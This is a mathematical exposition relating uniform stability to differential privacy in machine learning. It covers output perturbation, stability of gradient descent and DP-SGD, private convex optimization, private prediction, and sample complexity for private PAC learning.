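Let a model be a vector $w$ of $d$ parameters. Suppose that for every record $z$ the loss $\ell(w, z)$ is convex in $w$ and $L$-Lipschitz, which means that moving $w$ by a distance $r$ changes the loss by at most $Lr$. The training algorithm returns the minimizer of

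$$F_S(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(w, z_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2.$$

The penalty makes $F_S$ strongly convex: at a distance $r$ from the minimizer, $F_S$ is at least $\lambda r^2/2$ above its minimum.

Now replace record $z_j$ by $z_j'$ to get a neighbouring dataset $S'$. Let $w$ and $w'$ be the two minimizers and $r$ the distance between them. Strong convexity of the two objectives gives

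$$F_S(w') - F_S(w) \ge \frac{\lambda r^2}{2}, \qquad F_{S'}(w) - F_{S'}(w') \ge \frac{\lambda r^2}{2}.$$

When we add these inequalities, the penalties and the $n-1$ shared records cancel, which leaves

$$\lambda r^2 \le \frac{1}{n}\Big[\ell(w', z_j) - \ell(w, z_j) + \ell(w, z_j') - \ell(w', z_j')\Big] \le \frac{2Lr}{n}.$$

Dividing by $\lambda r$ gives $r \le 2L/(\lambda n)$, which bounds argument stability, the distance between the parameter vectors learned from neighbouring datasets. Since the loss is $L$-Lipschitz, multiplying by $L$ gives uniform stability $\gamma = 2L^2/(\lambda n)$, the same order that Bousquet and Elisseeff found.

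Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2009), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, derive the same distance for $L = 1$ and use it as the sensitivity $\Delta$ of the training algorithm. In their method, output perturbation, they train the model as usual and add a random vector $b$ to its parameters before releasing them. If $b$ has density proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon\|b\|/\Delta}$, the triangle inequality gives pure $\varepsilon$-differential privacy, as it does for the Laplace mechanism. Gaussian noise gives $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy.

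Without added noise, a stable algorithm may reveal its training data. A support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel is uniformly stable, but its classifier is a weighted sum of functions centred on training points, so anyone who receives the classifier can read those points from it. Chaudhuri and colleagues approximate the kernel with a random projection before adding noise to such a model.

### Noise and dimension in numbers

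Suppose $L = 1$, $\lambda = 0.01$, $n = 10{,}000$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$. Changing one record moves the minimizer by at most $2/(0.01 \cdot 10{,}000) = 0.02$, and because $L = 1$, the uniform stability is also 0.02. The factor $\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}$ in the Gaussian mechanism is about 5.3, so the noise has standard deviation $0.02 \cdot 5.3/0.5 \approx 0.21$ in each coordinate. With 100 parameters, the noise vector has length about $0.21 \cdot \sqrt{100} = 2.1$, roughly a hundred times the maximum distance that changing one record can move the minimizer.

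| Records $n$ | Distance bound, also $\gamma$ | Noise per coordinate | Noise length, $d = 100$ | Noise length, $d = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 2.1 | 21 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0021 | 0.021 | 0.21 |

The stability bound doesn't contain $d$ because it bounds the length of a single displacement. The noise has to hide a displacement in any direction, so it must be added to every coordinate, and its total length grows like $\sqrt{d}$. If the loss at $w = 0$ is at most 1, the minimizer has length at most $\sqrt{2/\lambda} \approx 14$. With 10,000 records and 10,000 parameters, the noise is longer than any model the algorithm could have learned. Pure privacy requires even more noise. The average length of Chaudhuri and colleagues' noise is $d\Delta/\varepsilon$, which is 4 in 100 dimensions and 400 in 10,000.

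How much the noise increases the loss depends on the loss function. If the loss is the distance between $w$ and the record, noise in every direction affects it. But a linear model predicts $w \cdot x$, and if the input $x$ has length at most 1, the Gaussian noise changes the prediction at a fixed $x$ by an amount whose standard deviation is at most 0.21, regardless of the number of dimensions.

The second row of the table somewhat understates the noise needed. With a million records, $\delta = 10^{-6}$ equals $1/n$, which is too large, though lowering it to $10^{-8}$ raises the noise by only 15%. The choice of $\lambda$ matters more. A fixed penalty keeps pulling the model towards zero however much data there is, so one normally reduces $\lambda$ as $n$ grows. If $\lambda = 1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.01 for the smaller dataset and 0.001 for the larger one, a hundredfold increase in data cuts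 the noise only tenfold.

The derivation for output perturbation applies to the exact minimizer, but real optimizers stop early. If each run stops within a distance $a$ of its minimizer, the sensitivity rises by up to $2a$. To keep $a$ below 0.001 in the example, the optimizer must bring the objective to within $5 \cdot 10^{-9}$ of its minimum. Choosing $\lambda$ by comparing results on sensitive data also leaks information. Chaudhuri and colleagues handle this by training candidate models on disjoint parts of the data and choosing among them with the exponential mechanism.

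They also propose objective perturbation, which adds a random linear term to $F_S$ before minimizing it. It was generally more accurate than output perturbation in their experiments, but its privacy proof requires stronger assumptions about the loss, including that it has a second derivative.

### Why stable losses are not enough

The noise in output perturbation depends on argument stability. A bound on $\gamma$ alone is not enough, because parameters can change a lot without affecting any loss. Suppose we give the model an extra parameter that no loss depends on, and the training algorithm stores the first person's income in it. The losses are as stable as before, but noise of 0.21 would not hide the income. No amount of noise computed from $\gamma$ would be safe, because the algorithm could multiply the income by any factor before storing it without changing $\gamma$.

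Strong convexity rules this out, because then every direction affects the loss. Suppose each individual loss is $\lambda$-strongly convex and the algorithm minimizes their average on $S$. At the neighbouring model $w'$, the average loss on $S$ is at least $\lambda r^2/2$ above its minimum. Uniform stability limits the same difference to $\gamma$, so

$$r \le \sqrt{2\gamma/\lambda}.$$

Watson, Rozemberczki and Sarkar (2020), in *Stability Enhanced Privacy and Applications in Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove this bound and use it to set the noise for algorithms whose loss stability is known. A direct bound on the distance is better when one is available. With $\gamma = 0.02$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, the bound from loss stability gives a distance of 2, while the direct derivation gave 0.02, so the noise per coordinate would rise from 0.21 to 21. The square root appears because a smooth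 function is nearly flat around its minimum, so a tiny change in loss can correspond to a much larger change in the parameters.

### Stability of gradient descent

Most training algorithms take many small steps instead of solving directly for a minimizer. If two runs use datasets that differ in one replaced record, the difference between them might grow at each step. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) showed that for smooth convex losses, the difference grows only at steps that use the replaced record.

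A loss $f$ is $H$-smooth if moving $w$ by a distance $r$ changes the gradient by at most $Hr$. A gradient step with step size $\eta$ takes $w$ to $w - \eta\nabla f(w)$. Start from two points $u$ and $v$ and let $g = \nabla f(u) - \nabla f(v)$. After one step on the same loss, the squared distance between them is

$$\|u - v\|^2 - 2\eta\, g \cdot (u - v) + \eta^2\|g\|^2.$$

For a convex $H$-smooth function, a standard inequality gives $g \cdot (u - v) \ge \|g\|^2/H$. The new squared distance is then at most $\|u - v\|^2 - \eta(2/H - \eta)\|g\|^2$, which is no larger than the old one as long as $\eta \le 2/H$. The parabola $f(w) = Hw^2/2$ shows why this limit is needed. A step multiplies $w$ by $1 - \eta H$, which stays between $-1$ and $1$ exactly when $\eta \le 2/H$.

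Now run stochastic gradient descent on two neighbouring datasets, drawing the same random positions in both. At each step the algorithm picks one of the $n$ records at random. With probability $1 - 1/n$ it picks a shared record, and the distance between the runs does not increase. With probability $1/n$ it picks the replaced record, and because gradients have length at most $L$, the distance grows by at most $2\eta L$. After $T$ steps the expected distance is at most $2L\eta T/n$, so

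$$\gamma \le \frac{2L^2\eta T}{n}.$$

With $L = 1$, $\eta = 0.01$ and one pass over 10,000 records, the bound is 0.02, the same as for the regularized minimizer. The two bounds agree whenever $\eta T = 1/\lambda$, so stopping early has the same effect on the stability bound as a stronger penalty. If the losses are $\lambda$-strongly convex and the steps are small enough, each step on a shared record multiplies the distance between the two runs by at most $1 - \eta\lambda$, so differences from earlier steps shrink. Hardt and colleagues then get a bound of $2L^2/(\lambda n)$ for any number of steps.

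A bound on the expected distance is not enough for output perturbation, however, because the noise must also cover runs where the distance is larger than average. If the algorithm picks the replaced record five times, the two runs can end up five times as far apart as after one pick. The simplest remedy is to go through the data once in a fixed order. Each record then affects exactly one step, and the distance is at most $2L\eta$ in every run.

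### Losses with corners

The hinge loss of a support vector machine has a corner where the gradient jumps, so two models can move apart even when they train on the same record. For example, with the loss $|w|$ and step size 0.01, one gradient step moves a model at 0.001 to $-0.009$ and a model at $-0.001$ to 0.009. The distance between them grows from 0.002 to 0.018.

Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, worked out how bad this can get. Convexity still guarantees that $g \cdot (u - v)$ is not negative, so a step on a shared record adds at most $4L^2\eta^2$ to the squared distance. Over $T$ steps the distance itself therefore grows like $\sqrt{T}$ and not like $T$. Up to a constant factor, the bound on the expected distance after at least one pass is

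$$L\left(\eta\sqrt{T} + \frac{\eta T}{n}\right).$$

For $\eta = 0.01$ and $T = n = 10{,}000$, the second term is 0.01 but the new first term is 1, which makes the bound useless for losses in $[0,1]$. Taking more, smaller steps fixes this. With $n^2 = 10^8$ steps of size $10^{-6}$, both terms are 0.01. The extra term is provably unavoidable in high dimensions. The proof uses a loss with many corners around the starting point and depends on starting at exactly that point. It is not known whether a random start would avoid the problem.

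### Noise at every step

Private training usually adds noise during training instead of at the end. The standard algorithm is DP-SGD, introduced by Abadi and colleagues in 2016. At each step it draws a random batch of records and computes a gradient for each one. It clips any gradient longer than a threshold $C$ to length $C$, averages the results, adds Gaussian noise, and takes a step. Clipping limits how much one record can change the average, so each step is an instance of the Gaussian mechanism. The privacy losses accumulate over the $T$ steps by composition. With more careful accounting than simple addition, the noise per step needs to grow only like $\sqrt{T}$.

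One might expect the noise to appear in the stability bound as well. Sebag, Franceschi and colleagues (2025), in *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models*, state a bound for DP-SGD with a constant step size in which it does not:

$$\gamma \le \frac{2LC\eta T}{n}.$$

The noise cancels, as it did for the noisy mean of $n$ bits. Each expected loss depends only on the distribution of its own run, so we may calculate both with the same batches and the same noise vectors. Sebag and colleagues note that independent noise in the two runs would add a term of order $\eta\sigma\sqrt{T}$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level. That term describes the distance between two separately trained models and does not affect the difference between their expected losses.

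For smooth convex losses whose gradients never exceed $C$, clipping has no effect, and Hardt and colleagues' argument proves the bound. With $L = C = 1$ and the earlier step size and sample size, $\gamma$ is at most 0.02 at every noise level, so adding noise doesn't improve this stability bound. The same algorithm has no useful privacy at $\sigma = 0$, but we can make its privacy as strong as we like by increasing $\sigma$. Its stability determines how much noise we need to add to make it private.

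### Private stochastic convex optimization

Stochastic convex optimization is the problem of finding a model with nearly the lowest population risk when the loss is convex. Two limits apply to private algorithms. Even without privacy, the excess risk is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ in the worst case, because the sample is finite. Privacy adds an error of order $\sqrt{d}/(\varepsilon n)$, which already appears when the goal is only to minimize the empirical risk. Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2019), in *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Optimal Rates*, showed that a private algorithm can achieve

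$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon n},$$

ignoring constants and a factor that depends on $\delta$. No private algorithm can do better by more than such factors.

Earlier methods fell short of the optimal excess risk because of how they controlled the generalization gap. One approach bounds the gap for all models at once, but for some convex problems that bound is no better than $\sqrt{d/n}$, which is uninformative when there are as many parameters ($d$) as records ($n$). Another, used by Bassily, Smith and Thakurta in 2014, relies on privacy itself. Privacy at level $\varepsilon$ limits the expected gap to about $\varepsilon$, so a small gap requires a small $\varepsilon$, which requires more noise. The gap $\varepsilon$ and the noise error $\sqrt{d}/(\varepsilon n)$ balance at $\varepsilon = d^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$, which gives an excess risk of the same order. With $n = d = 10{,}000$,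 that rate is 0.1, compared with an optimal rate of 0.02 at $\varepsilon = 1$.

The 2019 algorithm avoids this trade-off by giving the two jobs to different tools. It runs noisy gradient descent, sets the noise for the required privacy, and uses the direct stability bound for generalization. Let $B$ be the largest allowed length of $w$. The expected excess risk of the averaged model is then at most

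$$\frac{B^2}{2\eta T} + \frac{\eta L^2}{2}\left(1 + \frac{16\,T d\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2 n^2}\right) + \frac{L^2\eta T}{n}.$$

The first term is the error from stopping before the optimizer has converged. The second comes from random batches and privacy noise. The third is the uniform stability of the algorithm, which bounds the expected generalization gap and contains neither $\varepsilon$ nor $d$. The stability bound for the average of the models from all the steps is half the bound for the last model. When $d$ is small compared with $\varepsilon^2 n$, about $n$ steps of size $B/(L\sqrt{n})$ make all three terms of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is the same rate as without privacy.

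This algorithm needs large batches to keep the noise down, and with $d \le n$ it computes about $n^{3/2}$ gradients, or a million for 10,000 records. In *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Feldman, Koren and Talwar (2020) reach the same rate with about $n$ gradients, as few as the best non-private methods need. They use each record only once, so every gradient comes from fresh data. This means they don't need stability for generalization and can use it for privacy instead.

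One of the two algorithms from Feldman and colleagues repeats output perturbation. A single round is too noisy for general convex losses. The penalty adds about $\lambda$ to the error and the noise adds about $\sqrt{d}/(\lambda\varepsilon n)$, so the best choice of $\lambda$ leaves an error of $d^{1/4}/\sqrt{\varepsilon n}$. The algorithm instead splits the data into a logarithmic number of parts. On the first part it runs ordinary gradient descent, whose sensitivity is $2L\eta$, and adds Gaussian noise to the result. This result only has to be closer to a good solution than the starting point was, so it can tolerate a lot of noise. The next part starts from there with a smaller step size, which reduces the sensitivity and therefore the noise. By the last part the noise is negligible. Each record directly influences only one of the noisy releases, and everything after that release is post-processing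 with respect to that record, so the privacy parameters don't add up.

Their other algorithm adds noise at every step and releases only the final model. Later steps on a smooth convex loss cannot increase the distance between two runs, and each one adds fresh noise, so a record used early is well hidden by the end. Records used near the end have little noise added after them, so the algorithm uses larger batches for them. The guarantee depends on releasing only the final model. Feldman and colleagues show that the average of all the intermediate models can be far less private, even though averages are usually the better choice in convex optimization.

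These fast algorithms need smooth losses, with $H$ up to roughly $\sqrt{n}$. For losses with corners, Bassily and colleagues (2020) reach the optimal rate with plain noisy gradient descent, but it takes $n^2$ very small steps, which they call impractical for large datasets. The stability proof carries over unchanged because the noise cancels here too. Plain output perturbation remains useful where speed matters most. *Output Perturbation for Differentially Private Convex Optimization* (2021) uses uniform stability to prove better population-loss bounds for this method than the 2014 bounds, at a much lower running time.

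### When the loss is not convex

Neural networks have non-convex losses, for which a single record can send training to a completely different solution. Let $w$ be a single number, and let all but one of 10,000 records have the loss $(w^2 - 1)^2/4$, which has a hump at $w = 0$ and valleys at $-1$ and $1$. The remaining record has loss $w$ in one dataset and $-w$ in the other. Gradient descent on the average loss is run once on each dataset, starting at $w = 0$ with step size 0.1. The first step moves the two runs by 0.00001 in opposite directions. Near the hump, each further step increases the distance between them by about 10%, and within 150 steps they are in opposite valleys, 2 apart.

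This example contradicts the DP-SGD bound of Sebag and colleagues, which they state without assuming convexity. All gradients here have length at most 1, so with full batches and no noise their formula gives $2 \cdot 0.1 \cdot 150/10{,}000 = 0.003$, but the actual difference in loss at a test record with loss $w$ is 2. In the proof, they mistakenly treat the updates as identical whenever the batch doesn't contain the replaced record. Once the runs have separated, they compute their gradients at different points, and the distance between the runs can then keep growing, as Hardt and colleagues had warned. The difference also depends on the noise level, because strong noise near the hump would make the choice of valley almost random in both runs, and their expected losses would be close.

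Sebag and colleagues use their bound to explain why privately trained diffusion models leak more about their training data than generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator. This explanation is unproven. They also measured the leak on handwritten digits at $\varepsilon = 10$, where an attacker guessed correctly whether an image was in the training set 58% of the time for the diffusion model and 50% for the GAN. The attacks on the two models were different, which may account for some of the gap.

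Hardt and colleagues do prove a bound for smooth non-convex losses, provided the step size shrinks at least as fast as $c/t$ at step $t$ for some constant $c$. A run is unlikely to meet the replaced record early, since the chance of meeting it in the first $t_0$ steps is at most $t_0/n$. By the time it does, the steps are too small to carry the runs far apart. Ignoring constants, the result is

$$\gamma \lesssim \frac{T^{\,Hc/(Hc+1)}}{n}.$$

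The bound depends heavily on $Hc$. For 10,000 records with $L = c = 1$, the full formula gives 0.09 after ten passes if $H = 1$, but 0.93 after a single pass if $H = 100$. The bound also does not help with output perturbation, because it does not limit the distance in runs that use the record early. The probability of those runs would have to be included in $\delta$, which would then be at least of order $1/n$.

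DP-SGD is private for any loss, convex or not. Its privacy proof needs only the clipping threshold, the noise level and the number of steps, because clipping limits how much one record can affect each step, whatever the model's current parameters. For a neural network, the argument therefore goes from privacy to stability. The noise makes training private, and privacy guarantees some stability, although at a constant $\varepsilon$ the guaranteed $\gamma$ does not shrink as the dataset grows.

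## Are the two notions equivalent when only predictions are released?

Uniform stability and differential privacy are much closer to equivalent when users see only the model's predictions. For a single binary prediction, uniform stability with parameter $\gamma$ is the same as $(0, \gamma)$-differential privacy, and adding a little randomness gives pure differential privacy. The equivalence weakens as users request more predictions, because seeing enough of them is equivalent to seeing the model.

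*Privacy-preserving Prediction* (Dwork and Feldman, 2018) formulated the setting in which only predictions are released. Credit bureaus and many cloud services already work this way. A customer submits an input and gets back a score or a label. Hiding the model does not by itself protect the training data. In 2017, Shokri and colleagues used only query access to models on Amazon's and Google's prediction services to infer whether given records were in the training data.

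Let $M$ be an algorithm that takes a dataset $S$ and a query point $x$ and returns a prediction $M(S, x)$. It gives $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-private prediction if, for every fixed $x$, the output $M(S, x)$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private with respect to $S$. For binary labels, the definition only limits how much one record can change the probabilities of the two labels. Every differentially private model gives private predictions, because computing a prediction from the model is post-processing. The converse fails, because a model can store someone's income in a parameter that never affects a prediction.

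### Both directions for a single prediction

Suppose $M$ gives $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-private prediction, and let $z = (x, y)$ be a test point. Computing the loss $\ell(M(S, x), y)$ from the prediction is post-processing, so the loss is private too. The earlier proof that privacy implies stability therefore applies to the distribution of the prediction at $x$ instead of that of the whole model. For losses in $[0,1]$, the expected loss is uniformly stable, with the same bounds on $\gamma$ as before.

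For binary labels and $\varepsilon = 0$, private prediction is equivalent to uniform stability under the 0/1 loss, as Dagan and Feldman (2020) point out in *PAC learning with stable and private predictions*. The expected 0/1 loss at $(x, y)$ is the probability of predicting the wrong label. Bounding its change by $\gamma$ for both values of $y$ therefore bounds the change in each label's probability by $\gamma$, which is $(0, \gamma)$-private prediction. The equivalence for whole models required stability for every loss function, but the 0/1 loss is enough here because a binary prediction has only two possible values.

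For real-valued predictions, Dwork and Feldman start from a learner $A$ whose prediction at every point $x$ moves by at most $\gamma$ between neighbouring datasets:

$$|A(S, x) - A(S', x)| \le \gamma.$$

Stability of the predictions can be a stronger condition than stability of the loss. For example, the hinge loss is zero for every score beyond the margin, so a score could jump from 2 to 200 without changing the loss. The distinction matters little in practice, because the usual proofs of uniform stability first bound the change in the predictions and then use that to bound the change in the loss.

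For a fixed $x$, the prediction is a number with sensitivity at most $\gamma$, so adding Laplace noise of scale $\gamma/\varepsilon$ makes it $\varepsilon$-private. The noise has average size $\gamma/\varepsilon$, so if the loss is $L$-Lipschitz in the prediction, the expected loss rises by at most $L\gamma/\varepsilon$. If the loss is $H$-smooth in the prediction, the expected loss rises by at most $H\gamma^2/\varepsilon^2$, because the noise is symmetric and its first-order effect averages to zero.

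The noise no longer depends on the number of parameters. In the earlier example with 10,000 records, one record moved the regularized minimizer by at most 0.02, so a linear model's prediction on an input of length at most 1 also moves by at most 0.02. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the Laplace noise added to the prediction has scale 0.04. Output perturbation needed a noise vector of length 2.1 for 100 parameters and 21 for 10,000 parameters.

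Dwork and Feldman use this to avoid the cost of high dimension in convex regression. One pass of gradient descent on smooth convex losses gives predictions with stability of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, so with noise the excess loss is of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

With $n = 10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, both terms are 0.01, so privacy adds about as much error as the limited sample does. For a private model with 10,000 parameters, the privacy term $\sqrt{d}/(\varepsilon n)$ from the previous section would be 0.1.

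### Flipping binary labels

Adding Laplace noise to a binary label doesn't produce a label, so binary classification needs another way to convert stability into privacy. A stable learner may predict label 1 with probability 0 on $S$ and probability $\gamma > 0$ on $S'$, and no finite $e^{\varepsilon}$ bounds the ratio of these probabilities. Dagan and Feldman fix this by flipping the prediction with a small probability $\alpha$, so each label always has probability at least $\alpha$.

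Suppose the stable learner predicts a given label with probability $p$ on $S$ and $p'$ on $S'$, where $|p - p'| \le \gamma$. After the flip, the first probability becomes $(1-\alpha)p + \alpha(1-p) = \alpha + (1 - 2\alpha)p$, which is at least $\alpha$ when $\alpha \le 1/2$. The ratio of the new probabilities is

$$\frac{\alpha + (1-2\alpha)p}{\alpha + (1-2\alpha)p'} = 1 + \frac{(1-2\alpha)(p - p')}{\alpha + (1-2\alpha)p'} \le 1 + \frac{\gamma}{\alpha}.$$

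The formal statement uses $\gamma = \alpha\varepsilon/2$, which bounds the ratio by $1 + \varepsilon/2 \le e^{\varepsilon/2}$. The predictions are therefore $(\varepsilon/2)$-private, and $\gamma = \alpha\varepsilon$ would be enough for $\varepsilon$-privacy.

Flipping turns an error rate of $e$ into $e + \alpha(1 - 2e)$, so it adds at most $\alpha$. The requirement on $\gamma$ is stronger: for $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the learner needs $\gamma \le 0.0025$. In the other direction, private prediction at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ guarantees only $\gamma \le 0.05$. Converting stability to privacy and back therefore weakens the stability guarantee by a factor of about $1/\alpha$, which is 20 here.

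### PAC learning and the VC dimension

Learning theory measures how demanding such requirements are by the number of examples a learner needs. The standard model is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. In the realizable case, an unknown function from a known class $C$ labels the examples, and the learner must produce a predictor that, with probability at least $1 - \beta$ over the sample, has error at most $\alpha$ on new data. Agnostic learning drops the assumption about the labels and requires only that the error be within $\alpha$ of the lowest error in $C$.

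The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of $C$ is the largest $d$ for which classifiers in $C$ can produce all $2^d$ labelings of some set of $d$ points. Thresholds on a line, which label points below some cut-off 0 and the rest 1, have VC dimension 1. A single point can receive either label, but no threshold labels the smaller of two points 1 and the larger 0.

From here on, $d$ is the VC dimension, and sample sizes omit constants, logarithmic factors and the dependence on $\beta$. Without a privacy or stability requirement, learning takes about $d/\alpha$ examples in the realizable case and $d/\alpha^2$ in the agnostic case. Any class with finite VC dimension is therefore learnable, even if it contains infinitely many classifiers.

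### Averaging and voting

A deterministic classifier with hard labels has only the trivial stability $\gamma = 1$, but averaging many such classifiers gives a smaller $\gamma$. To do this, we split the data into $r$ disjoint parts, train a classifier on each, and predict 1 with probability equal to the share of classifiers that vote for 1. Replacing one record affects only one part, so it changes at most one vote and moves the probability by at most $1/r$. In general, averaging models from $r$ disjoint parts divides their stability parameter by $r$. If the loss is convex, the loss of the average is at most the average of the losses, so averaging does not reduce accuracy.

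Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used this argument in 2010 to show that every learnable class has a uniformly stable learner. This learner needs $1/\gamma$ times as much data, or $d/(\gamma\alpha^2)$ examples in the agnostic case.

Averaging alone does not give pure privacy, because one changed vote can raise the probability of a label from 0 to $1/r$. In the realizable case, Dwork and Feldman replace the average with a soft majority vote, which outputs each label with probability proportional to $e^{\varepsilon v/2}$, where $v$ is the number of votes for that label. This is the exponential mechanism with two candidates, and it is $\varepsilon$-private because one record can change each count by at most 1.

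The soft vote is accurate because good classifiers mostly agree. Take $r = 6\ln(4/\alpha)/\varepsilon$ classifiers, rounded up, each with error at most $\alpha/4$. By Markov's inequality, the inputs on which at least a third of the classifiers are wrong make up at most a fraction $3\alpha/4$ of all inputs. On the other inputs, the correct label leads by at least $r/3$ votes, and the algorithm outputs the wrong label with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon r/6} \le \alpha/4$, so the total error is at most $\alpha$. For $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this takes 263 classifiers.

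The method needs about $d/(\varepsilon\alpha)$ examples, and Dwork and Feldman prove that no private predictor can do much better. They take $d$ points that the class can label in every possible way, and label them at random. With at most $d/(8\varepsilon)$ examples spread evenly over these points, a typical point appears only about $1/(8\varepsilon)$ times. Because the predictor is private, flipping the point's label in so few examples changes the probability of each prediction there by only a modest constant factor, so the predictor must be wrong on that point too often. This proves the bound for a constant error. For smaller $\alpha$, the proof puts most of the probability on one uninformative point, which multiplies the required sample size by about $1/\alpha$.

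### Thresholds on a line

Learning thresholds privately can take far more examples when the algorithm releases the model than when it releases only predictions. On an ordered domain of $N$ points, learning a threshold with pure differential privacy takes about $\log N$ examples. Approximate privacy reduces this to about $\log^* N$, the number of times one must take the logarithm of $N$ to reach 1. This number is only 5 for $N = 2^{65536}$, but it grows without limit. No differentially private algorithm can therefore learn thresholds over an infinite domain, although their VC dimension is 1. Private prediction with the soft vote needs about $1/(\varepsilon\alpha)$ examples on any domain, including the real line.

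A published threshold reveals something about where the data lie. *An Õptimal Differentially Private PAC Learner for Concept Classes* (Yan, 2025) restates the known result that learning a threshold privately is equivalent to privately finding a number near the median of a dataset. A single prediction at a point $x$ reveals only one noisy bit about which side of the threshold $x$ is on.

Dwork and Feldman also give a threshold algorithm for the agnostic case, where the classifiers in a vote may disagree. To answer a query $x$, the algorithm reads the training examples from left to right, up to and including $x$, and keeps a running score $v$ that starts at 0. A label of 1 raises the score by 1 and a label of 0 lowers it by 1, but the algorithm clips the score to the interval $[-c, c]$ after every step. At the end it outputs 1 with probability

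$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon v/2}}{1 + e^{\varepsilon v/2}}, \qquad c = \lceil 2\ln(2/\alpha)/\varepsilon \rceil.$$

Removing one example changes the score by at most 1 at that step. Every later step moves the scores with and without the example by the same amount and then clips them, which cannot push them further apart. Replacing an example is one removal and one insertion, so the final score changes by at most 2 and the probability of either label changes by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. The same kind of argument shows that gradient descent is stable on smooth convex losses.

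Clipping lets the algorithm change its prediction quickly. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the limit $c$ is 74. After 5,000 examples labelled 0, the score is $-74$ and the algorithm predicts 0 with probability 97.6%. If the labels then switch to 1, the score returns to zero after 74 more examples, whereas without clipping it would take 5,000.

To bound the error on the training data, Dwork and Feldman separate two kinds of examples. When an example leaves the score at $c$ or $-c$, its label agrees with the score, and the chance of a mistake is at most $\alpha/2$. Every other example moves the score across one of the $2c$ gaps between neighbouring integers. The score crosses each gap alternately upwards and downwards, so the labels at these crossings alternate between 1 and 0. The algorithm makes at most one expected mistake on each consecutive pair of crossings. Any fixed threshold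 also gets about half of an alternating sequence wrong, except near the point where the threshold switches. The algorithm therefore makes at most $3/2$ more mistakes per gap than the best threshold, or $3c$ in total. With about 8,850 examples, its expected training error is within 0.05 of the best possible.

The resulting predictor can change its probabilities at every training example, so its accuracy on new data does not follow from the usual VC-dimension arguments. Dwork and Feldman instead derive it from private prediction. Swapping a training record for a fresh one changes the probability of a mistake by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so the expected error on new data is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the expected training error. For $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ up to 1, this gives an expected error of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the sum of $\alpha$ and the lowest error of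 any threshold, a bound that does not depend on $N$.

### When can the model itself be private?

The VC dimension determines whether a class is learnable with stable or private predictions. Learning with a private model has a stricter requirement, which depends on the Littlestone dimension. In online learning, examples arrive one at a time, and the learner guesses each label before seeing the correct one. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes the best learner makes in the worst case. For thresholds on $N$ points, an adversary can keep asking about the middle of the remaining range and declare every guess wrong. Each mistake halves the range, so the dimension is about $\log_2 N$, and it is infinite on an infinite domain.

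A class has an approximately private learner exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. According to *Private Component-by-Component Learning* (Karni and Tsfadia, 2026), two papers from 2019 and 2020 proved the two directions. The number of examples needed is known less precisely. For a class of Littlestone dimension $D$, every private learner needs at least about $\log^* D$ examples. The first general upper bound was doubly exponential in $D$, and later work reduced this to about $D \log D$.

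Several researchers conjectured that the number of examples a private learner needs is near the lower bound whenever the VC dimension is small. Yan's 2025 paper proved this for every class of VC dimension 1. In November 2026, Stemmer and Tsfadia showed in *Refuting the Log-Star Conjecture for Private Learning* that the conjecture already fails at VC dimension 2. They constructed classes of Littlestone dimension $D$ for which every private learner needs about $D \log D$ examples, at $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = n^{-1.1}$. Dwork and Feldman's vote needs about $2/(\varepsilon\alpha)$ examples to make a single private prediction on the same classes, however large $D$ is.

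Stemmer and Tsfadia's proof relies on access to the whole model. The training examples come from a hidden nested sequence of sets, and finding an element of the largest set is hard under differential privacy. Anyone who holds an accurate model can find such an element by testing the model on many inputs, which a user with only one query cannot do.

### Agnostic learning and the price of privacy

In the agnostic case, good classifiers need not agree on most inputs, so a majority vote may have higher error than the individual classifiers. Dwork and Feldman therefore average the predictions of about $1/(\varepsilon\alpha)$ classifiers and add Laplace noise to the average. Each classifier needs $d/\alpha^2$ examples, for a total of $d/(\varepsilon\alpha^3)$.

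Dagan and Feldman first improved the stable learner. Their algorithm draws a random subset containing a fraction $\gamma/2$ of the data and lists one classifier from the class for each way the class can label that subset. It then uses the exponential mechanism, with privacy parameter $\gamma/4$, to choose a classifier that does well on the full dataset, and predicts with it. Replacing a record affects the list only if the record is in the subset, which has probability $\gamma/2$. The choice from a given list adds at most another $\gamma/2$, so the predictions have stability $\gamma$. This takes about

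$$\frac{d}{\gamma\alpha} + \frac{d}{\alpha^2}$$

examples, and Dagan and Feldman prove a matching lower bound. When $\gamma = \alpha$, the first term is no larger than the second, so stability at that level is essentially free.

The same algorithm does not give a private model, because replacing a record in the subset can add a new classifier to the list. Hopkins, Kane and colleagues find this difference more generally in *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (2023). Their simple procedure builds a finite list of candidates from unlabelled data and then selects from the list. It extends many properties, including uniform stability, from finite classes to every learnable class, but for privacy it works only in a weaker form, in which the unlabelled data are public.

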